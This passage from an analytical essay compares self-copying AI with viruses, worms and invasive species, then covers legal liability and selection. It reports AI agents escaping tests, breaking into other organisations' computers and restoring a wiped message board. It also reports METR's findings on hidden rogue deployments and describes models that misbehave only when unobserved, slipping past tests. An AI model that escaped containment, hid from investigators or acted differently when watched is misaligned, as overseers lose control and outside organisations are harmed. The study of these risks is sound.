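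The last reply, from biology, is that intelligence is overrated. The chemist Leslie Orgel is credited with the rule that evolution is cleverer than you are. The history of influenza vaccines supports it, since expert forecasters regularly fail to predict how the virus will evolve. The virus has no foresight, but it tries an enormous number of variants at once. A thousand copies of an AI model would try far fewer variants than the bacteria in a single patient do, so a planner might well be easier to contain than a fast-evolving pathogen.

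That is a fair warning against assuming that planners are always worse. But smallpox failed for about 180 years to evolve a way round the vaccine, and people can make a blind search much harder by combining defences, as they do when treating tuberculosis. A planner could see that it needed two changes and make both before testing either. It could also use many copies of itself, as the AI worm did when several copies tried different attacks on the same difficult machine.

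### How well AI agents have withstood investigation

In May 2026 METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. The report studied whether agents inside these companies could set up a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small one, but they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

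The agents were good at engineering work that is easy to check, but noticeably worse at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting an opponent's actions, which are the abilities the argument about strategic adaptation depends on. METR also knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken extreme steps to gain lasting power, although they often overstepped their limits to finish a hard task. The finding is therefore good evidence that determined investigators could contain the agents of early 2026. The companies have since released stronger models, and METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

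The July incident at OpenAI is more recent and less reassuring. The agents' message board came back after being wiped, and staff had let the test continue after an earlier alert. This does not contradict METR's conclusion, because OpenAI had not yet begun a high-priority effort to stop the agents. In Fraser and colleagues' equation, a delay between the first symptoms and isolation counts as a larger θ, which makes an outbreak harder to stop whether or not the replicator caused the delay.

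## Responsibility for released organisms and self-spreading code

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' computers, though nobody at the company had told them to. Lawsuits and government inquiries in the United States and Europe now have to settle whether the company is responsible anyway. Courts faced this problem with viruses and computer worms long before there were AI agents. They cannot punish a virus or a worm, so they have to look for a person to hold responsible, and whether they find one depends largely on how much fault the law requires.

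### Four standards of fault

People intend a harm if they act to bring it about or, in many legal systems, if they know it is practically certain to follow. They are reckless if they know of a serious risk and take it without good reason. They are negligent if they take less care than a reasonable person would have, even if they are unaware of the risk. Under strict liability, people have to pay for a harm even if they took every reasonable precaution.

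Stuxnet's makers intended to break the centrifuges at Natanz. If NotPetya's makers knew the worm could reach companies outside Ukraine and didn't care, they were at least reckless towards those companies. If that possibility never occurred to them, they were negligent.

For negligence, American courts sometimes use a formula that the judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. A person should take a precaution if its cost B is less than the probability of the harm P times the size of the loss L:

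B < P × L

Suppose a better enclosure for infected animals costs $1 million and would prevent an escape that has a 1% chance of happening. If the escape would cost one neighbour $10 million, the expected loss is $100,000, so doing without the enclosure is not negligent. If the disease could spread and cost a whole country $1 billion, the expected loss is $10 million, and doing without it is negligent. The loss from an escape is very hard to estimate for anything that copies itself, so two careful people could disagree about whether a precaution was necessary.

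### The conviction of Robert Morris

In 1990 a jury convicted Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The relevant part punished anyone who intentionally gained unauthorised access to certain computers and thereby prevented others from using them, causing a loss of at least $1,000. Morris argued that "intentionally" applied to the loss as well as the access, so prosecutors had to prove that he meant to stop people using their computers. The Second Circuit rejected this argument in 1991 and held that he only had to intend the access.

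The judges found the grammar inconclusive, so they looked at the law's history. The 1984 version had put "knowingly" before the access and again before the damage. In 1986 Congress replaced the first "knowingly" with "intentionally" and removed the second. A Senate report explained that Congress wanted to protect people who accidentally got into someone else's files, which is a concern about access rather than damage.

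Prosecutors pointed out that other parts of the Act mentioned a mental state twice, apparently because Congress repeated the requirement when it wanted to. Morris replied that those parts needed two mentions because they required two different mental states. The judges found this plausible, but it could not explain why the 1984 version had used the same word twice. A House report that called the offence "malicious damage" also supported Morris's case, but the judges gave it little weight.

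Morris also argued that he had only exceeded his authority, since he had accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley. The judges replied that his worm guessed passwords and used flaws in other programs to enter computers where he had no account. He received three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050, and had to pay for his supervision. Dealing with the worm had cost some sites more than $53,000 each.

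The ruling held Morris responsible for damage he had tried to avoid, because he had intentionally accessed computers without authorization. Congress later divided the offence by degree of fault. A first offender now faces up to ten years in prison for intentional damage, usually up to five for reckless damage, and usually up to one for damage that was neither.

### Dangerous things that escape

John Rylands and Jehu Horrocks broke no law when they had a reservoir built for their mill in Lancashire. Disused mine shafts lay under the site, and in 1860 the water burst through them and flooded Thomas Fletcher's mine. The contractors had been careless about the shafts, but the mill owners had not known of them. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), the House of Lords still held the owners liable. Lord Cranworth said that someone who brings a dangerous thing onto their land is responsible if it escapes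 and does damage, "however careful he may have been".

Lord Cairns limited the rule to "non-natural" uses of land. Such a use was later defined as a special use that brings increased danger to others, according to an Oxford University Press teaching text. According to *Case Brief*, a summary of the judgment, the judge Colin Blackburn excused an owner if the victim was at fault for the escape, and perhaps if an overwhelming force or an act of God caused it. Later courts also excused owners when a stranger had deliberately caused the escape.

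The rule seems to fit a laboratory that keeps a dangerous virus, but an English case from 1966 shows how little of the harm from an escape it may cover. Cattle auctioneers sued a research institute, alleging that foot-and-mouth virus had escaped from it and led the authorities to close the local markets. The judge assumed for the sake of argument that this was true, but ruled against the auctioneers because they had lost only income and had no land or cattle that the virus could damage. Much of the cost of an epidemic is of this kind, because people lose work and trade without catching the disease.

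English courts have since added that the owner must have been able to foresee the kind of damage that occurred. Australia's highest court abolished the separate rule in 1994 and made such cases part of negligence law.

### Two rabbit viruses

Paul-Félix Armand-Delille, a retired French physician, wanted to get rid of the rabbits on his estate west of Paris. He had read about the use of myxoma virus in Australia, and in 1952 he infected two rabbits with it. *Studies in the epidemiology of infectious myxomatosis of rabbits* dates the start of the European epidemic to June of that year. By the end of 1954 the virus had killed perhaps 90% of the wild rabbits in France and had spread to several other countries.

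He intended to kill the rabbits on his own land, but reportedly expected the estate's walls to keep the virus in. If he believed that, he was negligent, since mosquitoes were already known to have carried the virus across much of Australia. If he suspected that insects might carry it over the wall and went ahead, he was reckless. Rabbit breeders and hunters were furious, while many farmers and foresters were delighted. In 1955 a court fined him 5,000 francs, about $14 at the exchange rate of the time. The next year a senior forestry official presented him with a gold medal that had a dead rabbit on one side.

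In 1995 Australian government scientists were testing rabbit calicivirus in pens on Wardang Island, off South Australia. By October the virus had reached the mainland, probably carried by flies, and within about two months it had killed an estimated 10 million rabbits. The scientists had permission for the trial and had set up a quarantine, so they were at most negligent, if a reasonable team would have done more to keep insects out. No court appears to have decided whether they were. The government approved a general release in 1996.

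Australian law already had a procedure for deliberate releases. In 1980 beekeepers and graziers won a court order against the release of insects that would eat Paterson's curse, a weed they found useful. Parliament responded with the Biological Control Act of 1984, which lets the government approve a release after weighing objections. People harmed by an approved release cannot sue over it, so they may go uncompensated.

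New Zealand's authorities refused permission for calicivirus in 1997. Farmers smuggled it in and spread it, and the government soon legalized its use because it could no longer contain the virus. In both countries, officials approved the virus when it was already spreading. Punishing someone after such a release may deter others, but it doesn't remove the virus, and by then many people may be glad to have it.

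### Modified organisms

The Nagoya–Kuala Lumpur Supplementary Protocol, the main treaty on liability for released organisms, covers only living modified organisms, which have new combinations of genes created through biotechnology. It would not have covered either rabbit virus. Countries adopted the treaty in 2010, and it took effect on 5 March 2018. The United States is not a party.

The protocol applies when a modified organism that has crossed a border does significant damage to biodiversity. The "operator", meaning anyone in direct or indirect control of the organism, must then inform the authorities and take steps to limit or repair the damage. If the operator fails to act, the authorities can do so and recover the cost. Countries can make exceptions for natural disasters and wars, and can limit the amount an operator has to pay.

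The protocol lets each country choose between strict liability and a standard based on fault. Its definition of an operator is hard to apply to anything that spreads by itself, because after a while nobody controls it. Countries can avoid this problem by naming the developer, exporter or permit holder as the operator, which assigns responsibility to whoever had control earlier.

### Who paid for NotPetya

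In 2020 American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over NotPetya and other attacks, but Russia was unlikely to extradite them. The drug company Merck put its losses from NotPetya at about $1.4 billion and filed claims with its insurers, who refused to pay because the policies excluded losses from "hostile or warlike action" by a government.

A New Jersey court ruled for Merck in December 2021, and an appeals court agreed in May 2023. The appeals judges held that the exclusion required military action, and that an attack on a company through accounting software did not count, even if a government was behind it. Merck and the remaining insurers settled on undisclosed terms in January 2024, shortly before the state's supreme court was due to hear the case.

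The courts in this case interpreted a contract and did not decide who was to blame for the worm. Merck's insurers bore part of the cost and ultimately passed it on to other customers through premiums, while the people who wrote the worm paid nothing. Later victims may be worse off, because the insurance market Lloyd's of London has since told its members that their cyber policies must exclude some losses from state-backed attacks.

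### Many contributors

Others besides NotPetya's makers contributed to Merck's losses. The NSA had lost control of EternalBlue, the Shadow Brokers had published it, and the company behind M.E.Doc had failed to protect its updates. If any of them had acted differently, Merck might have lost much less. A test that picks out everyone whose act was necessary for the harm could therefore include all of them.

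In a large outbreak, no one may be responsible under the same test. Suppose 1,000 copies of an AI system are running, their number doubles every three days, and the owner of one computer ignores the copy on it. Removing that copy would delay the outbreak by log₂(1000/999) doublings, or about six minutes. Each owner's neglect therefore makes almost no difference, although the outbreak would end if they all removed their copies.

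Responsibility is also harder to assign when the spread was unforeseeable. Earlier rabbits had failed to overrun Australia, so it's hard to call Thomas Austin negligent by the standards of his time for releasing his, though anyone who did the same today would not have that excuse. Courts often require people to have foreseen the kind of harm but not its full extent. That is a sensible rule for replicators because the extent of the harm they cause is difficult to predict.

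Later acts by other people can also affect who is responsible. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that a later act usually breaks the chain of responsibility if it is free and intended to cause the harm. By that reasoning, the NSA is not responsible for what others did with EternalBlue. But the chain may hold if the later act is exactly what the first person should have guarded against. In 1970 the House of Lords ruled that the government could be liable for damage to a yacht by young offenders who had slipped away from their guards at night, because boys on an island full of yachts were likely to do just that. This case is closer to that of OpenAI's agents than the reservoir case is, since the boys made their own choices and the guards had a duty to watch them.

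Blackburn's exception for the victim's own fault might have covered the many WannaCry victims who had not installed the patch. It would be harsh to apply it to patients who lost appointments at English hospitals, since they had no say over the hospitals' computers. The owner of an unpatched computer can also be both a victim and a contributor to the harm, because the computer can pass the worm to others.

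### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a responsibility gap. People can fairly hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if that person knows enough about its behaviour and can control it. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer meets this condition, or the operator does after being properly instructed. But a machine that learns while in use changes its own behaviour, so neither can fully predict or control what it will do. Matthias concluded that nobody could justly be held responsible for some of its actions. He thought society would have to accept this or give up such machines, and that giving them up was unrealistic.

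A common reply is that the fault lies in releasing something one can't predict or recall. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but people blame the driver for deciding to drive. On this view, Morris is at fault for choosing to release a worm he could not call back.

The reply works well for Morris but less well when the release was reasonable. A doctor who prescribes a drug with rare side effects that nobody can predict for a given patient is not automatically at fault when one occurs. A company might likewise test an AI system thoroughly, release it for good reasons and still cause a disaster. Calling every such release a fault would make "fault" mean little more than bad luck.

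Strict liability can fill part of the responsibility gap, because a company can owe compensation without deserving blame. It still leaves nobody to blame, but that may be tolerable if nobody did anything wrong. The reply also depends on someone having decided to release something. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test, so the decisions to examine are about running, containing and monitoring the test.

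### Strict liability for AI

The American legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed strict liability for harm from training and deploying advanced AI, modeled on the rules for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. Any form of liability is limited by what a company can pay. Suppose a release has one chance in a thousand of doing $1 trillion of damage, and the company could pay at most $100 billion. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the company expects to pay only $100 million, so it has too little reason to be careful.

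Weil proposes adding punitive damages in smaller accidents that indicate a larger danger, and requiring insurance. If the same release also had a one in ten chance of causing an accident that the company could pay for, adding $9 billion to the damages for that accident would supply the missing $900 million in expected costs. However, to set that amount, a court would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has not happened, and experts disagree enormously about such chances.

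The European Union has taken a more limited approach. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability that would have made fault easier to prove. A separate directive on defective products covers software, including AI, that reaches the market after 9 December 2026. Victims have to prove that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that its maker was negligent. A court can reduce the maker's liability if the victim was at fault, but not because someone else contributed to the damage, for example by exploiting a security flaw. Only individuals can claim compensation, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not.

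The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Lawyers could dispute whether this exclusion covers model weights that a large company gives away to attract customers.

Suppose one person removes the refusals from an open-weight model, another tells a copy to replicate, and the copy spreads. The second person is clearly at fault but may be impossible to find. The first made the spread easier, yet might escape the duties that the EU's AI Act places on developers. The Commission's guidelines generally treat someone who modifies a general-purpose model as its new provider only if the change takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, and removing refusals takes far less. That leaves the original developer, who can be found and may have money but can't recall the weights or supervise the people who use them.

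Strict liability for that developer would follow the logic of *Rylands v Fletcher*, except that courts have excused owners when a stranger deliberately caused the escape. It might also end open releases of capable models, since no developer could estimate how much it might owe. That would be a serious loss to the researchers and small companies that rely on such models. Negligence may be the better standard because it can get stricter as knowledge improves. A developer who published weights before anyone had seen a model copy itself could hardly have foreseen the harm, but since Air and colleagues' experiments, developers have reason to test for self-copying before they publish.

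### The cases and inquiries of 2026

Since 1 January 2026, California law has barred people who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that it "autonomously caused the harm". This blocks the simplest use of Matthias's argument in court. Defendants can still dispute whether they caused the harm or could have foreseen it, so the rule does not impose strict liability.

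The first suit over the Hugging Face break-in relies on this law. The non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology filed it on 29 September. The group argues that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). It wants court orders against further unauthorised access, not damages (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

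The non-profit was not the victim, so it has to show an injury of its own, and it points to dozens of hours its staff spent briefing people about the incident. It also has to prove what OpenAI knew, because the law it accuses the company of breaking forbids "knowingly" accessing computers without permission or causing such access. Morris knew that his worm would enter other people's machines, whereas OpenAI says it did not intend the break-in. Barring the defence of autonomy stops the company from blaming the agents, but it doesn't prove what the company knew. The non-profit's best evidence may be its allegation, which Bot Mutiny describes, that OpenAI took the compromised software store offline on 5 July and resumed the tests two days later.

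California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a second suit on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses talk of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. It alleges that the company "ignored or missed" signs of the escape, which would suggest recklessness if OpenAI knew of the signs and negligence if it missed them. According to Farrell (2026), in *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent*, Bonta compares OpenAI's conduct to a public nuisance and wants the court to order changes and impose financial penalties. OpenAI replies that the state has singled it out for problems that other AI companies share.

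The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began an inquiry in the summer. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported in October that the agency was looking for possible violations of consumer protection law. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, describes 50-page demands to each company for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. In the latest reported step, on 26 October, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. It said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, but did not name them.

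The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices without having to prove that a company meant harm. It could therefore pursue a company that had misled customers about its safeguards, regardless of who or what carried out a break-in. Its powers apply less naturally to harm suffered by an outside company that wasn't a customer.

The European Commission's inquiry concerns containment more directly. It covers the attack on Hugging Face and a separate incident in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations during testing. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but that the Commission's AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. It asked, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

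As of 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission could open formal proceedings in December or January. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales.

The Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during tests, so some lawyers doubt that the Act applies. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The exemption also does not cover testing "in real world conditions", and the Commission may be able to argue that the tests fell outside it because OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents ended up in the real world. The companies could answer that they never meant to test anything there.

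## Which AI risks the cases capture and which they miss

Courts can look for someone to hold responsible only after an AI system has done harm. The argument from viruses, worms and invasive species is about a catastrophe that has not happened, so it depends on whether its premises are true.

The analogy's starting point, that things without goals or minds have caused catastrophes, is true. Smallpox alone killed hundreds of millions of people. But computer worms, the most like AI of the three cases, have done the least harm. Boudry points out that people have been fighting malicious software for decades without a truly catastrophic outcome.

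### Whether copying made them dangerous

About 66 million years ago an asteroid hit what is now Mexico, and roughly three quarters of all species died out. The asteroid did not copy itself, use a host or adapt, so a mindless thing can cause a catastrophe without most of the properties on the argument's list.

Copying still mattered for viruses, worms and invasive species. If SARS-CoV-2 had been unable to copy itself, the first person who breathed it in would not have fallen ill. If Thomas Austin's 24 rabbits had been sterile, they would have done little damage before they died.

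Total harm is roughly the number of copies multiplied by the harm each one does. Copying can turn a tiny start into an enormous total, but a single machine that does $1 billion of damage at once is as costly as a million copies that each do $1,000.

Something harmful can also spread because people make copies of it. Chlorofluorocarbons, gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, cannot reproduce, but factories made millions of tonnes of them because they were useful and seemed harmless. The gases damaged the ozone layer around the world. An AI system with a hidden fault could become just as widespread because customers liked it.

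### AI compared with the cases, property by property

The argument also assumes that AI has or could acquire the dangerous properties. This is partly true, but AI has some of them in a very different form.

| Property | Virus | Worm | Introduced animal | Self-copying AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a copy | some of a cell's materials | almost nothing | food, and months or years | a large file to move and expensive hardware to run it |
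| Copying errors | common in some viruses, rare in others | practically none | a few in each offspring | practically none in the weights |
| Source of variation | mutation and exchange of genes | mostly programmers | mutation and mixing of parents' genes | people, and models that rewrite prompts, notes or code |
| Dependence | living cells | computers with a particular flaw | food and a suitable climate | powerful computers and electricity |
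| Range of abilities | narrow | narrow | fairly narrow | broad |

Cost makes AI a worse replicator than a worm. A model of 100 gigabytes is about 250 million times as large as Slammer.

Perfect copying preserves a replicator's useful traits but gives selection no variation, which it needs. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich apply Godfrey-Smith's idea that a population can be more or less Darwinian. They class most computer viruses as a marginal case because their copies don't vary. When cells copy DNA, they initially get about one letter in 100,000 wrong, then correct nearly all of the errors. The few that remain provide enough variation for evolution.

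The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research points out that AI systems could also pass on what they have learned and improve by design, without waiting for a beneficial mutation. *Instrumental succession* compares the training of language models to Lamarckian inheritance, in which parents pass on traits they acquired during life, because the words and phrases people use most become part of the model.

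Boudry and Friederich add that developers borrow improvements from one another and make large changes at once, which reduces the role of natural selection. That seems right, but a less Darwinian process is not necessarily safer. Bacteria, for example, can spread antibiotic resistance by passing genes to one another.

A self-copying AI's hosts are machines, so it could harm people for some time without losing them. But people run the power stations and make the chips those machines need. If the AI killed most people, power cuts and worn-out hardware would probably stop it too, since a system without goals would not plan to replace the workers. This is a reason to think an AI without goals is more likely to cause a terrible disaster than human extinction.

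The largest difference between these cases and AI is generality. A cold virus can only cause infections, but the same AI model can write software, imitate a relative's voice and operate machinery. Boudry and Friederich contrast AI with nuclear power, where regulators can concentrate on known failures such as a loss of coolant. Nobody can list in advance all the ways a general AI system might fail, and the history of viruses is little help in predicting them.

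### From "could" to "probably would"

Even if all the premises are true, the argument establishes only that an AI without goals could cause a catastrophe, not that it is likely to. Most things that copy themselves do little damage, as introduced species and early DOS viruses show.

Even if each AI system without goals is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, the overall risk from many such systems can be high. Suppose one system has a 50% chance of getting loose and, if it does, a 20% chance of continuing to spread. If it spreads, it has a 10% chance of becoming seriously harmful, and people then have a 20% chance of failing to stop it in time. The chance of a catastrophe is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.2%. If developers released 500 such systems and their chances were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 63%. These figures are invented, and real systems would not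 be independent, because they would share flaws and people would learn from the early failures.

Müller and colleagues think the uncertainty is no reason to wait. They cite the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry objects that people who apply this principle tend to ignore what they lose by doing without a technology. Denmark and several other countries, for example, suspended AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine because of blood clots, although the disease caused far more of them.

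Boudry accepts that the case for caution is stronger when the harm would be catastrophic and permanent, so there is less disagreement than the exchange suggests. But someone still has to judge which catastrophes are likely enough to prepare for, and the example of a virus doesn't show which ones are.

### What the comparison gets right

Viruses, worms and invasive species are a good guide to what happens when copies of an AI system are running in many places that no one controls. No single action can stop every copy, as Robert Morris discovered within hours of releasing his worm. The copies can spread faster than people can respond, as the Slammer worm did, and some of the damage is permanent, as when the brown tree snake wiped out bird species on Guam.

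The cases also show that simple things can do great harm. *Robot Evolution* argues that evolving robots would need only the intelligence of an animal to do significant harm. Many weak robots might also accomplish together what none could alone, as ants and wasps do.

The comparison also captures the risk of selection for spread. If people delete the copies of a program that slow their computers down, the copies that use little computing power survive. Over time the program becomes harder to notice, although no copy has tried to hide.

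### What it leaves out

A virus cannot lie to the people who investigate it or give up a gain today to reach an aim next year. Hendrycks makes a similar point about a nuclear meltdown, in which radiation may spread but does not plan against the people trying to contain it. We can therefore learn very little from these cases about deception and long-term planning, which matter most to people who fear an AI takeover.

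A takeover would not require copying either. One system in one data centre might gain control of a company or an army through the people who took its advice. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* is wrong to claim that computers can't be an existential threat without self-reproduction, which is only one route to disaster.

A single machine could do enormous harm without having a goal or a mind, and without copying itself. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported five American missile launches because its satellites had detected sunlight reflected off clouds. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. If the system had been able to launch missiles automatically, it might have started a nuclear war.

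AI companies already run many copies of their models for paying customers, so a harmful model could reach millions of people without leaving its maker's servers. In that case there would be no outbreak to detect, and how far the model spreads would not depend on R0. The comparison also misses this risk because it suggests that the trouble begins with an escape.

People may also hand power to AI willingly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks et al., 2023) describes AI systems that help create a company or a piece of infrastructure so complicated that it eventually needs AI to run it. Influenza doesn't spread by being useful to people, so a crop is a better comparison for this risk. By the 1840s about a third of Ireland's people depended mainly on potatoes, which they grew because a small plot could feed a family. When a disease destroyed the crop, they couldn't quickly replace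 it, and about a million people died.

### Manheim's objection to the comparison with biology

David Manheim argues in *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* that the differences between biological risk and AI risk matter more than the similarities. A pathogen attacks bodies, which change slowly and have evolved defences. AI could also do harm through computers, courts, governments and markets, few of which have comparable defences. Doctors can fight epidemics with tested methods, and they know which diseases to report and to whom. Manheim found almost nothing equivalent for AI.

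Some of this is out of date because Manheim wrote when the effect of the EU's AI Act was still unclear. The European Commission can now fine developers of general-purpose models. The point about the range of targets is less dated.

One commenter objected that pathogens also attack crops and ecosystems. Manheim replied that other hosts are generally well adapted too. That is too strong, because the rabbits exposed to myxoma virus in 1950 had no adaptation to it. Another commenter doubted that anyone understands the immune system well enough to predict whether a new vaccine would cause an autoimmune reaction. Manheim answered that laboratory tests and trials can settle such questions, even if they are expensive, while nobody can verify that an AI system is safe without deploying it.

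The most important objection was that similarities and differences can't be added up to give a general verdict on an analogy, because an analogy is good or bad only for a particular point. The commenter who made it used himself and Manheim as an example. They are almost the same in a discussion of hearts and blood vessels, but probably not in a discussion of favourite films.

Manheim agreed that a careful person could use the comparison in this way, but said that most people don't. He accepted the claim that AI is advancing exponentially and that COVID-19 showed the need to act early, but rejected the claim that AI needs the same regulation as pathogens. The commenter seems right about how analogies work, and Manheim may well be right that most people don't use them so carefully. Slammer, for example, is a good analogy for how little time defenders might have, but a bad one for what an AI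 agent would do after they responded.

### Whether selection would make AI selfish

Hendrycks's argument is about selection more than spread. He claims that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and that competition between companies and between armed forces will let selection shape AI. He calls a system selfish if it spreads its own kind at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. For example, a company that has to cut costs will probably keep an AI system that is built into every part of its work and drop one that is easy to switch off. Similarly, a system instructed not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one instructed not to break it, so it may make more money.

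Boudry and Friederich reply that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. Lewontin's conditions also cover dog breeding, but the tendency towards selfishness comes from blind selection, in which nobody chooses. Breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient, often by killing the ones that attacked people. Some breeders have bred dogs to fight, so Boudry and Friederich do not assume that a domesticated AI would be safe.

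They also doubt that competition necessarily makes products more dangerous. Airlines compete for passengers, yet flying has become much safer. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am, and the legal costs helped bankrupt it. But a plane crash is public, and the airline's own customers are among the victims. A fault in an AI system may stay hidden for years and may mostly harm people who never chose the product.

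Hendrycks anticipated the point about breeding. He argues that developers struggle to remove traits that a system shows only when nobody is checking, and that careful developers can't prevent others from building more ruthless systems. By the time people notice a problem, they may also depend on a system too much to withdraw it.

Müller and colleagues, whom Boudry quotes, add that farmers bred animals for traits such as fur colour or the taste of milk, which did not affect the farmers' control over them. Developers, they argue, select AI for cognitive ability, and people control animals through superior cognitive ability. Boudry replies that chess programs now play far better than any grandmaster and are no harder to control. This is weak evidence about AI agents, because a chess program can only choose moves.

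Müller and colleagues also argue that developers can judge a complex system only by its behaviour, so they may miss rare failures. If 10,000 tests produce no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 at the usual 95% confidence limit, or 300,000 failures in a billion uses. Boudry answers that dog breeders managed for thousands of years without understanding genes. They did, but they could tolerate a few bad dogs, and Boudry and Friederich themselves mention potato varieties that turned out to be poisonous.

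The hardest objection to answer is that a system might deceive its breeders. Boudry and Friederich consider this objection almost circular, because a system that hides its selfishness must already be selfish. They say deception could evolve only if it built up over many generations without developers noticing it and selecting against it.

Something like this has happened with weeds. Farmers in East Asia who weeded their rice by hand pulled out the barnyard grass they recognised, and over many generations the surviving grass came to look like young rice. The grass needed no selfish motive for this to happen. According to *The concepts of "domestication" and "artificial selection" and their significance*, Darwin found that natural selection inevitably continues even in an environment that people have created.

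Tests could have the same effect on AI. Suppose that, out of 1,000 candidate models, 900 behave well, 90 misbehave during tests and 10 misbehave only at other times. If developers reject the 90, the share of bad models falls from 10% to about 1%, but the tests can't detect any of those that remain. If developers then build new models from the ones that passed, the hidden fault may become more common.

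The two sides also disagree about how close AI is to evolving without breeders. Müller and colleagues point to the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents produce new versions of themselves and the versions that do well on coding tests become parents of more. Boudry replies that the researchers are breeders because they chose the tests.

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems competing and reproducing without supervision would be a grave danger. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of domestic animals and plants that returned to the wild, notes that domestication can sometimes be reversed. But one of Boudry's readers pointed out that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than to bite them. An AI no longer under supervision might likewise keep its trained caution, unless someone had removed that caution first. Boudry and Friederich are more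 convincing than Hendrycks about traits that developers can see and customers dislike, but Hendrycks is more convincing about traits that appear only when nobody is observing the system.

### The argument from mutual benefit

Biology also offers a more hopeful argument, because most species do not wipe one another out. Many ignore or avoid each other, and some benefit from living together. In Ethiopia, gelada monkeys let wolves walk among their young. The wolves catch rodents more easily near the monkeys, and the wolves may keep other predators away. People could exterminate bees but protect them because they pollinate crops. A powerful AI with aims unlike people's might likewise do better by trading with people or avoiding them than by fighting them.

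There is no reason to expect greater ability to help cooperation, avoidance and conquest equally, although people who make the argument above say it would make all three easier and so should not change the odds. The United States had about 25 million horses and mules around 1920 and only about 3 million by 1960, because tractors and cars had replaced them, though nobody was hostile to horses. Hendrycks expects cooperation with AI to last only while people have something to offer it.

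The record of relations between species is also biased, because it leaves out species that others have wiped out. A survey of Guam today would miss the birds that the brown tree snake drove extinct and find only animals that have survived it. An AI without goals couldn't weigh fighting against trading, so a relationship that benefited both sides would have to arise by chance, by selection or because people arranged it.

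Biologist Paul Rainey and his colleague Hochberg take the idea of mutual benefit further. They propose that humans and AI could one day function as a single evolutionary individual, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence*. Two microbes once merged in this way to form the complex cells of animals and plants. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) counts only seven or eight major transitions of this kind in nearly four billion years.

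*Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* distinguishes transitions that only change how living things store and transmit information from those that also create a new unit for selection to act on. The merged microbes became such a unit because they reproduced together. People and AI models don't reproduce together, since children don't inherit their parents' chatbots and companies replace models every few months. A merger also wouldn't necessarily be good for both partners, since one of the two microbes lost most of its genes and can no longer live outside the cell.

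### When a replicator also has a goal

Something that replicates without a goal can help an agent achieve one. In 1520 smallpox reached Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, and killed a large part of its population, including the ruler. The following year Hernán Cortés and many thousands of Indigenous allies captured the weakened city. The virus spread without any aim, but the attackers might not have taken the city without it.

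In an AI system, the replicator could also be the agent. A person could supply the goal, as Air and colleagues did with the prompt that each copy passed on, or the system might acquire one. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), another version of Boudry's case, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that "You can’t fetch coffee if you’re dead". Russell means that almost any task gives a system a reason to keep running. Boudry thinks this relies on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected, and considers natural selection a better-proven source of selfishness.

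Either source might be enough, and selection could strengthen a goal that began in another way. Suppose 1% of copies treat staying in operation as an aim in itself, and this lets them leave 10% more copies per generation. Like the virus variant with the same advantage, they would become the majority in the 49th generation, after about 16 months if a generation lasted ten days. A system that could plan might make the same change to all its copies at once. Boudry and Friederich expect advanced AI to direct its own evolution in this way. That would no longer be blind selection, but it would not necessarily be safer.

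The goal could come from a person, and it need not be very ambitious. Someone could tell an AI agent to damage a rival company and to copy itself so that the attack could continue if defenders removed some of the copies. The copies would spread like a worm but still choose their targets as an agent does. Arresting the person who wrote the instruction would not stop the copies, because each one would still have it.
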